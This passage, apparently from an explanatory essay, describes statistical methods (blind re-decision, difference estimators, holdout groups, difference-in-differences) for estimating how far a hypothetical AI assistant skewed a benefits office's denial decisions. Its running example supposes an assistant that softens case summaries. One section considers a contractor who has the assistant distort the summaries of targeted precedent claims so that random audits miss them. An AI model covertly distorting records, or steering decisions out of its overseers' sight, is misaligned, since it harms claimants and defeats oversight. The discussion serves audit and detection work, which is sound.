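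The newspaper's comparison was more informative than a screen of LIBOR alone because it used prices that the people submitting the rates didn't set. The benefits office should compare its scores with something the assistant can't influence, such as the number of minutes a doctor says a claimant can stand. If a screen finds something odd, investigators have to read files and messages to learn why. Choosing which files to review is a separate sampling problem.

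### A human author can still have been influenced

Even if investigators could establish that chatbots drafted exactly 20% of the notes, the share of decisions that AI influenced could be far higher or lower. One caseworker might decide a claim from the original letters and have a chatbot write up the reasons. Another might read the assistant's briefing on back complaints, believe it, and write the next hundred denials without a chatbot.

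Even the first caseworker's note needs checking, because an AI asked to edit may change more than the style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models edited 86 essays written before ChatGPT, and found that the models changed the writing throughout.

The second caseworker is a harder problem. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could judge separately who wrote a text and who had its ideas. Some of the texts were stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the AI's ideas in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon identified them in only 30%. A model can use a story's plot, characters and order of events, but a denial based on the briefing may contain only one borrowed idea, that the evidence of severe limitation is lacking. Caseworkers wrote that in some denials long before the assistant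 was introduced.

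## What would fresh decisions on the same cases show?

Blind re-decision is a more direct test of whether a caseworker would have denied a claim without the assistant, which the wording of the denial can't show. Investigators give the claim to someone new, who sees neither the assistant's output nor the original outcome. If investigators pick the claims at random, fresh decisions on 1,000 of them also give an estimate for all 100,000.

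### The procedure

The benefits office could do it in six steps:

1. *Draw a random sample.* Investigators first save a copy of every original outcome, so that nobody can quietly correct the chosen claims. They then draw 1,000 claims by lot, approvals as well as denials.
2. *Rebuild each file from source documents.* For the former warehouse worker, these are the application form and the doctor's letter, preferably the doctor's own copy in case the office's scan has lost a page.
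3. *Remove the AI's output and the original outcome.* The summary, the recommendation and the decision notice all go, along with later papers that reveal the result, such as an appeal. The memo has to go too, or the comparison will miss its effect.
4. *Bring in deciders from outside the influenced staff.* The office's own caseworkers may still believe what they learned from the assistant. US food-aid rules contain a similar safeguard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* bars local staff from taking part in management reviews of their own areas.
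5. *Have two people decide some of the claims independently.* This shows how often careful people disagree when no AI is involved.
6. *Compare the fresh decisions with the originals.*

American unemployment offices already do something close to this. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*, investigators reconstruct the claims process for samples of paid and denied claims, using facts they have verified. They aren't blind to the original decisions, since the states draw paid and denied claims from separate lists. When they find an error, they also look for its cause and the party responsible. The benefits office could look for both by opening the original file after recording the fresh decision.

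Some files will be impossible to rebuild, and replacing them with easier ones could bias the results, because they may be missing for a reason connected with the influence. The audit-sampling standard of the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, requires an auditor who can't check an item by any suitable means to count it as an error. The office could instead calculate how much the missing files might change the estimated denial rate. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 files are missing, 12 of them originally denials and 28 approvals. If the office assumes that fresh decisions on all 40 would match the original ones, its estimate could be up to 1.2 points too high or 2.8 points too low.

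The panel's working conditions determine which baseline its fresh decisions measure. A panel with an hour for each file would find the delivery driver's undeclared earnings, so its decisions would be closer to the evidence baseline. To estimate the no-AI baseline, the panel has to work at the pace the office would have kept without the assistant.

### From 1,000 claims to 100,000

Suppose the 1,000 claims include 300 original denials. The panel turns 90 of those denials into approvals and 30 of the approvals into denials. Count a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. Then

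baseline = mean of all original decisions + mean of (fresh − original) in the sample

The 90 new approvals each contribute −1 and the 30 new denials each contribute +1, for a total of −60. Dividing by 1,000 gives −6 percentage points. The office denied 30% of all claims, so the estimated baseline is 24%.

A different sample would have given a slightly different answer. This chance error depends on how much the differences vary. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1164 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.1 points, so the interval runs from 21.9% to 26.1%. The office made a net 3,900 to 8,100 more denials than the panel would have.

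Investigators could also ignore the original decisions and use only the panel's 240 denials in 1,000 claims. The estimate would again be 24%, but the interval would run from 21.4% to 26.6%. They would need about 1,570 fresh decisions to match the first method's precision.

The first method does better because it removes some of the chance error from which cases were sampled. If the sample had contained 320 original denials and the panel had made the same changes, the fresh decisions alone would give 26%. But investigators know the true share of original denials was 30%, not 32%. The first method starts from the 30% and uses the sample only to estimate the correction, so it still gives 24%.

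Auditors and survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and it dates from the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers know it by the title of a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which combined many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical for an average, as Angelopoulos and colleagues had already noted.

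In the benefits office, the original decisions take the place of the machine predictions. However contaminated they are, they widen the interval but don't bias the estimate, provided that the sample is random and the fresh decisions are sound. The second condition is much harder to meet. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so if the panel is unusually lenient, or if it reads letters that doctors rewrote to suit the memo, the whole interval is in the wrong place.

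### Giving the original decisions less weight

If the original decisions are bad enough, using them can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the panel had changed 150 denials and 90 approvals. The correction would still be −6 points, but the margin would grow to 3.0 points, compared with 2.6 for the fresh decisions alone.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

baseline = fresh mean in the sample + λ × (original mean in all claims − original mean in the sample)

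This is the difference estimator when λ = 1, and it does not use the original decisions when λ = 0. The best value of λ is the covariance of the fresh and original decisions divided by the variance of the original decisions. In the main example it is about 0.66, which narrows the interval to between 22.1% and 25.9%.

Survey statisticians also had this version, and the US government uses it to measure errors in food aid. Each state reviews a sample of its own cases, and federal staff review some of those again. The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes a regression formula of the same form to adjust the state's error rate.

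*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++* of better intervals than the trusted sample gives alone holds only for large samples. In a small sample, estimating λ can add more error than the original decisions remove. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the two sets of measurements must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help, where n is the size of the trusted sample. That is 0.19 for 30 cases and 0.03 for 1,000. Denials and approvals aren't normally distributed, but with a correlation of about 0.7, the office has little to worry about.

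### One correction doesn't fit every group

The manager who wrote the memo would want to know whether back and joint complaints really deserve more denials than other claims. Suppose they make up a quarter of all claims, and the office denied 45% of them and 25% of the rest. If investigators subtract the overall correction of six points from both groups, they get 39% and 19%, and the gap is still 20 points.

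But the panel's changes may be concentrated in one group:

| | Back and joint complaints | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 250 | 750 |
| Denials changed to approvals | 50 | 40 |
| Approvals changed to denials | 5 | 25 |
| Correction | −18 points | −2 points |
| Original denial rate | 45% | 25% |
| Estimated baseline | 27% | 23% |

With a separate correction for each group, the gap shrinks to four points. Mozer proves that the error from using one pooled correction equals the difference between the groups' own corrections, here 16 points, and that a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The same applies when comparing months. If the provider updated the assistant in the fifth month, the correction for the first four months may be wrong for the rest.

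The group estimates are less precise because they rest on fewer claims. The 27% estimate has a margin of 5.4 points, so the remaining gap of four points could be chance. Investigators can narrow this margin with stratified sampling, in which they divide the claims into groups beforehand and decide how many to draw from each. Under a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, they sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its differences. Here that means drawing about 330 back and joint complaints and 670 other claims. This reduces the margin for back and joint complaints to 4.7 points but barely changes the margin for the whole office.

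### Ordinary disagreement

The 120 changed decisions can't all be attributed to the assistant, because two people can read the same complete file and disagree. Suppose two panel members independently decide 200 of the claims and reach different outcomes on 12, or 6%. At that rate, ordinary disagreement would change about 60 of the 1,000 decisions, roughly 30 in each direction. That would account for all the new denials and about a third of the new approvals.

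The disagreement mostly cancels out in the estimate of the denial rate, so the six-point correction still holds. It doesn't cancel out for individual claimants. About 30 of the 90 people whose denials became approvals may have been approved only because they had a different decider, and the comparison doesn't show which 30. If the warehouse worker is among the 90, investigators still have to read the letter and the summary to see whether the assistant changed the outcome.

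Disagreement between panel members also can't show whether the whole panel is stricter or more lenient than the office was. To find out, the panel could re-decide some claims from before the assistant arrived. If it denied 21% of them and the office had denied 22%, the panel would be one percentage point more lenient, and a better estimate of the no-AI baseline would be 25%.

The fresh decisions may need checking too, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a second correction for this. Two reviewers examine every sampled case, and an expert settles some of them. The expert's decisions correct the reviewers', which then correct the full dataset. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

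In a simple version for the office, a senior judge re-decides 200 of the panel's claims, chosen at random, and changes seven denials to approvals and five approvals to denials. This further correction lowers the denial rate by one point, from 24% to 23%, but with only 200 claims it has a margin of error of more than three points. The judge would probably rather see only the claims on which two reviewers disagreed. Chew and Williams allow those claims a higher chance of selection, but claims on which the reviewers agreed must also have some chance, because both reviewers can make the same mistake. Chew and Williams also define the right answer as whatever the expert procedure would produce, so whether the law and the evidence support 23% depends on the judge.

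### When the influence is rare

The usual interval fails when altered claims are very rare. If investigators check the 1,000 files and find no claim that the assistant altered, every difference is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the other 99,000 files could still contain altered claims.

A better approach is to calculate how common altered claims could be without any appearing in the sample. If a share p of all claims is altered, the chance that 1,000 draws include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, the office could still have about 300 altered claims. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same share. Lowering the limit to 30 claims would require sampling nearly 10,000 files.

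Auditors ran into this problem decades ago, because most entries in a company's accounts are correct. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* includes estimates of how often the usual ± interval misses the true total when errors are rare and all in the same direction. The true total should lie above a 95% interval only 2.5% of the time. When 1% of entries had errors, it lay above the interval 48.5% of the time with a sample of 100 and 14.4% of the time with a sample of 800. Investigators who find only two or three altered claims should therefore use an exact calculation instead of the ± interval.

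They also need a way to recognise an altered claim. Ordinary disagreement alone changes about 60 outcomes in the sample, so reviewers couldn't pick out three changed by the assistant from the outcomes alone. When influence is rare, it's better to compare each summary with the original letter and count the summaries that differ on a point that could decide the claim.

### When someone chose the cases

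The 0.3% limit gives every claim equal weight, but someone who wants to steer the office might need to distort only a few. Suppose the contractor had the assistant distort the summaries of 50 claims that the office was going to use as precedents. A random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing any given one of these claims, and about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing all 50. If the sample includes one, that claim changes the estimated denial rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Increasing the sample size would improve detection only slowly.

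To fix this, investigators can put the precedents, the claims behind the memo and any others with wide effects into a separate group and re-decide all of them. If there are 200, the panel still has time to re-decide 800 random claims from the rest. This protects the office only against someone who targeted cases that the investigators also recognise as important.

Auditors often sample by value instead. In monetary-unit sampling, they choose dollars at regular intervals through the accounts and examine the item that contains each one. If the office's claims totaled $500 million and investigators chose one dollar in every $500,000, a claim for $50,000 would have a 10% chance of selection and one for $5,000 a 1% chance. The sample has to be based on the amount claimed, because a denied claim pays nothing and would never appear in a sample based on payments. Sampling by value also makes a contractor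 who targets small claims more likely to escape detection.

More generally, investigators can give claims they consider risky a higher chance of selection, as long as they record that chance and divide each result by it afterwards. Suppose they rate 4,000 claims as high-risk and examine 400 of them, so that each stands for 10 claims. They also examine 600 of the other 96,000, each of which stands for 160. If the panel's decisions result in a net 120 fewer denials among the 400 and 30 fewer among the 600, the correction is 120 × 10 + 30 × 160 = 6,000 claims, or six points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 15 points, because high-risk claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of all claims. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) builds such weights into prediction-powered inference.

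In much recent machine learning work on risk-based sampling, each case has its own independent chance of selection, so nobody knows in advance how many cases the panel will get. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, recommend a method that keeps the unequal chances but fixes the total. They prove that in large samples, the result is at least as precise as with independent selection. The improvement is greatest when the predictions are poor, and an office with contaminated decisions should expect poor predictions.

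They also found that a simple random sample can beat both methods if a very bad predictor sets the chances of selection. The office should therefore not use the assistant's own confidence scores to decide where to look. Investigators may also be wrong about where the risk is, and weighting cannot correct for claims that could never have been selected, so every claim needs some chance of selection.

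### Michigan's second look

The state of Michigan re-decided tens of thousands of real cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer program called MiDAS to identify fraud by claimants and set penalties. In some cases the program made the finding alone, while in others it referred the case to an investigator. After criticism and a lawsuit, the agency reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the result:

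| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings, or about 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. Decisions that involved an investigator were clearly not always sound. The program may have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so we can't conclude from the table that they halved its error rate.

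MiDAS was neither subtle nor a language model. The reviewers knew the original outcome, since every case was a fraud finding, and they applied a different standard of evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to one practice. The agency had divided an employer's reported quarterly wages evenly among the weeks of the quarter and concluded that claimants had worked in weeks when they reported no pay. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this, and the agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't. In another 15% of reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

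The 70% is therefore closer to a comparison with the evidence baseline than to a measure of what the program changed. A reversal also didn't mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

The review left out the cases in which the program had found no fraud, so it could only reduce the number of findings. The benefits office would have the same problem if it re-decided only its denials. In the example above, ordinary disagreement accounted for about 30 reversals among the 300 denials in the sample. At that rate, re-deciding all 30,000 denials would reverse about 3,000, even if the assistant had never influenced anyone.

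The early results from Michigan were also misleading. In January, the Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% among the 22,427 automated cases reviewed. By May, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. Both figures were higher than the final ones, and neither batch was a random sample.

A random sample of 1,000 cases would have estimated the overall reversal rate to within about three percentage points. But the agency owed an answer to each of the 49,910 people in those cases, and reviewing only a sample would have corrected the record for at most 1,000 of them.

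## What do cases the AI never touched reveal?

Blind re-decision has new people decide old files. If some claims never went through the assistant, investigators can also look at how the office itself decided them. The comparison is fair only if those claims resemble the rest, so it matters why they missed the assistant. The best comparison comes from claims excluded by lottery. Staggered launches give a weaker one, followed by outages and bans, and a similar office that never had the assistant gives the weakest.

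### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of cases chosen in advance to be decided without the AI. Suppose the benefits office had randomly set aside 5% of its claims from the first day, and its caseworkers had decided those 5,000 without the assistant. If they had denied 25% of those claims, the no-AI baseline would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The same caseworkers would have handled both groups in the same months, and the factory closure would have affected both. Claims that caseworkers happened to decide without opening the assistant could not replace a holdout group, because caseworkers may have skipped it for the easiest files.

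Researchers have run this kind of trial on judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, based on age and criminal history, comes with a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and staff showed the judge the score only if the number was even. Across 1,891 first arrests, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signed promise without the score and 705 of 948 with it, about 75% either way.

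The score still changed some decisions. Staff had calculated it for every case, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them. The two matched in 69.9% of those cases, and in 75.5% of cases where the judge had seen the recommendation. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the changes cancelled out in the release rate. They didn't make the judge's decisions any more accurate. The benefits office could copy this design by having the assistant process the holdout claims too and locking the results away until the investigation.

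A later trial in four Utah counties found a larger shift. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 9,855 cases, judges released 18.3% of people without bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Utah's judges decided from paper files with no hearing, which may have given the score more weight, but the two places also differ in other ways. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That offers the benefits office little reassurance, because judges receive a risk score along with the file, whereas the assistant's summary often replaced the file.

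### Scores that become victims of their own success

There is also a theory of holdout groups, which comes from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) explains it using pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE estimates each woman's risk early in pregnancy, and doctors use it to decide who should take aspirin. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't give it to everyone.

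Let f be the probability that a woman develops the condition if her doctors have no score, and g the probability if they use one. The score should estimate f, because doctors want to know her risk under ordinary care. Suppose f is 10% for some group of women and aspirin halves the risk. Their score is 10%, their doctors prescribe aspirin, and 5% fall ill, so g is 5%.

A few years later, the developers update the score using recent records. Only 5% of these women fell ill in those records, so the new score puts their risk at 5%. If doctors prescribe aspirin only above 8%, they stop prescribing it to these women, and the illness rate returns to 10%. Such scores are called "victims of their own success" because the more illness a score prevents, the more the updated version underestimates the risk.

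In this example the next update would put the women back at 10%, and the cycle would start again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated updates can swing between two values indefinitely, or settle at a value where the score predicts the risk that results from acting on it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% fully treated. The score might settle at 30%, prompting milder treatment than the patient needs. The patient's risk would then really be 30%, so the score would look perfectly accurate.

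In general, g alone doesn't determine f. A recorded rate of 5% could come from women who were at 10% and took aspirin, or from women who were at 5% and took nothing. Prescription records would help, but a doctor might have prescribed aspirin without the score. The benefits office has the same difficulty, because its decisions from the nine months correspond to g and the no-AI baseline corresponds to f.

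### How many people to hold out

Women in the holdout group receive ordinary care without the score, and developers use their records to update it. If the group is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everyone else. If it's too large, too many women go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the number of people, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score was built from n held-out people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then hardly at all.

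The researchers' example uses a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score updated every five years, so N is 400,000. They looked for the holdout size that minimized the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. The best size was 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because cases can rise much faster when the group is too small. These numbers are illustrative, since the researchers didn't have the original ASPRE data and built synthetic data to resemble it.

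The paper also proves that if developers use holdout groups and can choose how often to update, the extra harm can grow as slowly as N to the power 2/3, where N is the population size. Extra harm is the harm beyond what doctors could achieve if they knew everyone's f exactly.

To see where that comes from, set all the constants to 1 and take a million patients a year. The best plan updates the score 100 times a year, using 100 held-out patients each time. Three costs then balance:

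- 10,000 patients a year go without a score, at a cost of 1 each.
- Each score rests on 100 patients, which costs everyone who uses it about 1/100, or 10,000 in total.
- Risks drift during the hundredth of a year between updates, which costs about another 10,000.

With eight million patients, the best plan has 200 updates of 200 patients each, and each of the three costs rises to 40,000. The population is eight times larger but the cost is only four times larger, so the cost per patient halves. If developers never update the score, or update it from records it has influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes, among other things, that risks change gradually and that a score's error shrinks in proportion to the number of patients used to fit it.

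Choosing the size of the holdout group is simpler for the benefits office because it wants to measure an effect rather than train a score. A holdout group of 5,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points whether the office handles 100,000 claims or a million, so a large organisation can hold out a smaller share.

### The objection to withholding a useful tool

If the score works, some women in the holdout group will develop pre-eclampsia because their doctors didn't have the score. Nobody asked for these women's consent, and they might reasonably expect a doctor to use every available tool. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors don't yet know which treatment is better, but the case for using the score is that it's already known to improve care.

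Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because the score becomes inaccurate for the entire population without a holdout group, while using one disadvantages only a small group. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two real systems to show when a holdout group might be acceptable. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. A holdout group might be defensible for SPARRA because its estimate is one of many things a family doctor considers, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a condition that can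 kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout group for these patients a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

Asking for volunteers would respect people's choice, but volunteers differ from everyone else. At the benefits office, they might be mostly people who distrust computers or have a lawyer. Keeping the AI out of whole hospitals or regions, chosen at random, treats neighbours alike but creates what Chislett and colleagues call "postcode lotteries" between areas.

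The objection assumes that the tool helps, so it is weaker for the benefits office, where nobody knew whether the assistant would help when it was introduced. Caseworkers would have read the held-out claimants' files, as they did for every claimant the year before, and those claimants would have avoided the softened summaries. They might have waited longer for a decision, though, and a few weeks without money can be serious. The office could reduce that harm by giving their claims more staff time, but then the two groups would differ in staff time as well as in whether the AI was used.

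### When the influence reaches the holdout group

When Twitter began ranking home feeds by algorithm in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users worldwide and kept them as a holdout group for years. They continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

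The researchers looked at posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020 and measured how much more likely users with ranked feeds were to see them than users without. A figure of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Ranking favoured the main party of the right over that of the left in six of the seven countries. The exception was Germany, where the difference could have been chance. For individual politicians, the researchers found no link between party and amplification.

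The 1% had never had a ranked feed, but ranking still affected what they saw, because they followed people who had one and shared posts from it. Huszár and colleagues say their figures therefore probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment changed the ranking it was measuring. If politicians had learned to write posts that the algorithm favoured, both groups would have seen those posts, so comparing the groups couldn't reveal that change.

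The benefits office would have a worse version of this problem. A caseworker who has read softened summaries all morning would bring the same expectations to a held-out claim after lunch. From the fourth month, the memo would apply to held-out claims too. If the summaries and the memo raised the holdout group's denial rate from 25% to 28%, investigators would measure the AI's effect as two points instead of five.

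Imai and colleagues looked for such spillover in Dane County. They tested whether the judge's decisions on one day depended on how many of the previous hearing day's cases had come with a score, and found no sign of it. But their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, which multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also compared one hearing day with the next, so it could have missed a slow shift in the judge's habits over the year, which would have affected cases with and without the score alike.

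Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues aren't much worried if staff learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to held-out cases. They treat it as one more change in ordinary practice that the next update will take into account, but it's part of the influence that investigators are trying to measure. The best protection is to hold out staff as well as claims, for example by giving one team no assistant and exempting it from any rule based on the assistant's briefings. The office would need many such teams, because with only one, investigators couldn't tell the assistant's effect from that team's own habits.

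### Staggered rollouts, outages and bans

Organisations that never planned a holdout group may have created a temporary one by accident, because few can install a new system everywhere at once. If twelve offices adopt the assistant one month apart, those still waiting show what happens without it. Chislett and colleagues report that researchers in Wales used a planned version of this design to test a score for emergency admissions. The order should be random, because if the keenest managers go first, their offices may already have been changing in other ways. The comparison also ends when the last office joins, which may be before the slow effects have built up.

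Suppose an outage takes the assistant offline for three days in its sixth month of use, and the office denies 28% of claims on those days instead of 30%. If caseworkers handled the usual mix of claims and didn't put off the hard ones, working without summaries lowered the denial rate by about two points. That is only the immediate effect, because the memo was still in force and the caseworkers still remembered five months of summaries.

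According to Bocconi University, researchers in 2023 randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a feed with or without the platform's algorithm, and the algorithm moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not reverse this shift, according to a summary of the study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. While the algorithm was on, it had led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds afterward.

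People can also get around a ban. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading such blocks rose. After those two days, work done under the ban could not be assumed to be free of AI.

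### Comparing two offices

If every claim in the office went through the assistant, investigators can look for similar cases elsewhere. *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes* (Lowder, 2021) matched 2,631 defendants who had received a risk assessment with two groups who had not. Matching can only account for what the records contain, so the groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

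Difference-in-differences accounts for some of those hidden differences by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose a second benefits office in a similar town never had an assistant.

| | Year before | Influence period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the assistant | 22% | 30% | +8 points |
| Comparison office | 21% | 23% | +2 points |

The second office's rate rose by two points without any AI, perhaps because of the economy. Investigators assume the first office's rate would have risen by the same amount without the assistant, which puts its baseline at 22 + 2 = 24%. The assistant's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 8 − 2 = 6 points, or 6,000 claims.

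One office can be stricter than the other. If the second had always denied five points more, that gap would appear in both years and cancel out. But the comparison only works if both denial rates would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Nobody can observe this directly. Investigators can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, but even if they always did, a new local event could have changed one rate and not the other. If the factory closure affected only the first town and added a point to its denial rate, the true baseline would be 25% and the assistant's effect five points.

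The margin of error is also larger than you might expect from the number of claims, because even if each office decides 100,000, the comparison is still between only two offices. If the gap between them used to change by two points from year to year for no known reason, the six-point estimate could easily be off by two points. Using twenty comparison offices instead of one would help.

Suppose the manager of the second office reads the first office's memo, finds it sensible and copies the requirement for a second medical report. The second office's denial rate then rises to 26% instead of 23%. That is an increase of five points, so the estimated effect shrinks to 8 − 5 = 3 points and the estimated baseline rises to 27%. Nothing has changed in the first office, but the estimate now leaves out half of the assistant's effect because the assistant has indirectly influenced the second office too.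 If the copying had brought the second office's total increase to eight points, the estimated effect would have been zero.

The second office could truthfully tell investigators that it had never used the assistant, so they would have to ask where its rules came from as well as which software it ran. They could restrict the comparison to the months before it copied the memo, but that would also leave out the memo's effect in the first office. An office in another country, with different law, is less likely to have copied anything, but it's also less likely to have been developing in the same way as the first office.

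### Fewer people will work without AI

All these comparisons need people to do the work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when studying how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

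METR tried again from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided listing tasks that would take them twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

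This biases the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer holds back the two tasks where AI helps most, the study measures a drop from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes those two tasks before assignment.

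In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of its size. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

Each of METR's proposed redesigns has a drawback. More people might comply with shorter, better-paid experiments, but these would miss slow effects. Fixed tasks would stop developers from selecting tasks, but the tasks would no longer be their own. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would prevent task selection but put off even more developers.

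Asking people to estimate the difference is easier but less reliable. In METR's survey of May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such estimates had been from measured results in the past. In one analysis, Epoch AI had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it used AI judges to estimate how long the work would have taken such engineers. That would be an awkward substitute for investigators who suspect an AI of shaping people's judgement.

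The benefits office should still start a holdout group when it first becomes suspicious, because the group will show what the assistant is doing now. But caseworkers who are used to summaries may hand the held-out files to a colleague or paste them into a private chatbot. Those who do read the files themselves may have lost some of their skill at reading long ones. A holdout group started in the tenth month would therefore show how the office decides after its assistant has been taken away, not how it would have decided if it had never had one.

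## Can the influence be subtracted by calculation?

Suppose the benefits office has no holdout group, no comparable office nearby and no caseworkers who still work unaided. It still has its 100,000 decisions from the nine months. If investigators could calculate what the assistant had added to them, they could subtract it:

observed = true + influence

The observed denial rate is the baseline plus the assistant's influence, which gives one equation with two unknowns. A rate of 30% could be a baseline of 25% plus five points of influence, 22% plus eight, or 33% minus three, and the decisions fit all three equally well. Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. More decisions made with the assistant would measure the 30% more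 exactly, but no number of them would show how much of it is baseline and how much is influence.

Comparing groups doesn't help either. The office may deny more claims from rural clinics because the assistant gives their letters too little weight or because the claims are weaker, and comparing denial rates can't show which. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls bias of this kind "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Every method of subtraction therefore needs either an assumption about how the influence works or information from outside the data.

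### Removing a recommender from film ratings

A recommender system suggests films, users watch and rate some of them, and the ratings shape the next suggestions. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover the ratings users would have given without the recommender, using only a single table of ratings with no dates. They call this "impossible without strong modeling assumptions", and they make five:

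1. The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from the user's ratings of similar items. If the user follows the recommendation and agrees with it, the prediction enters the table as a rating.
2. Nobody knows which recommendations each user followed, so an average probability stands in for them.
3. The recommender hardly changes a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's ratings.
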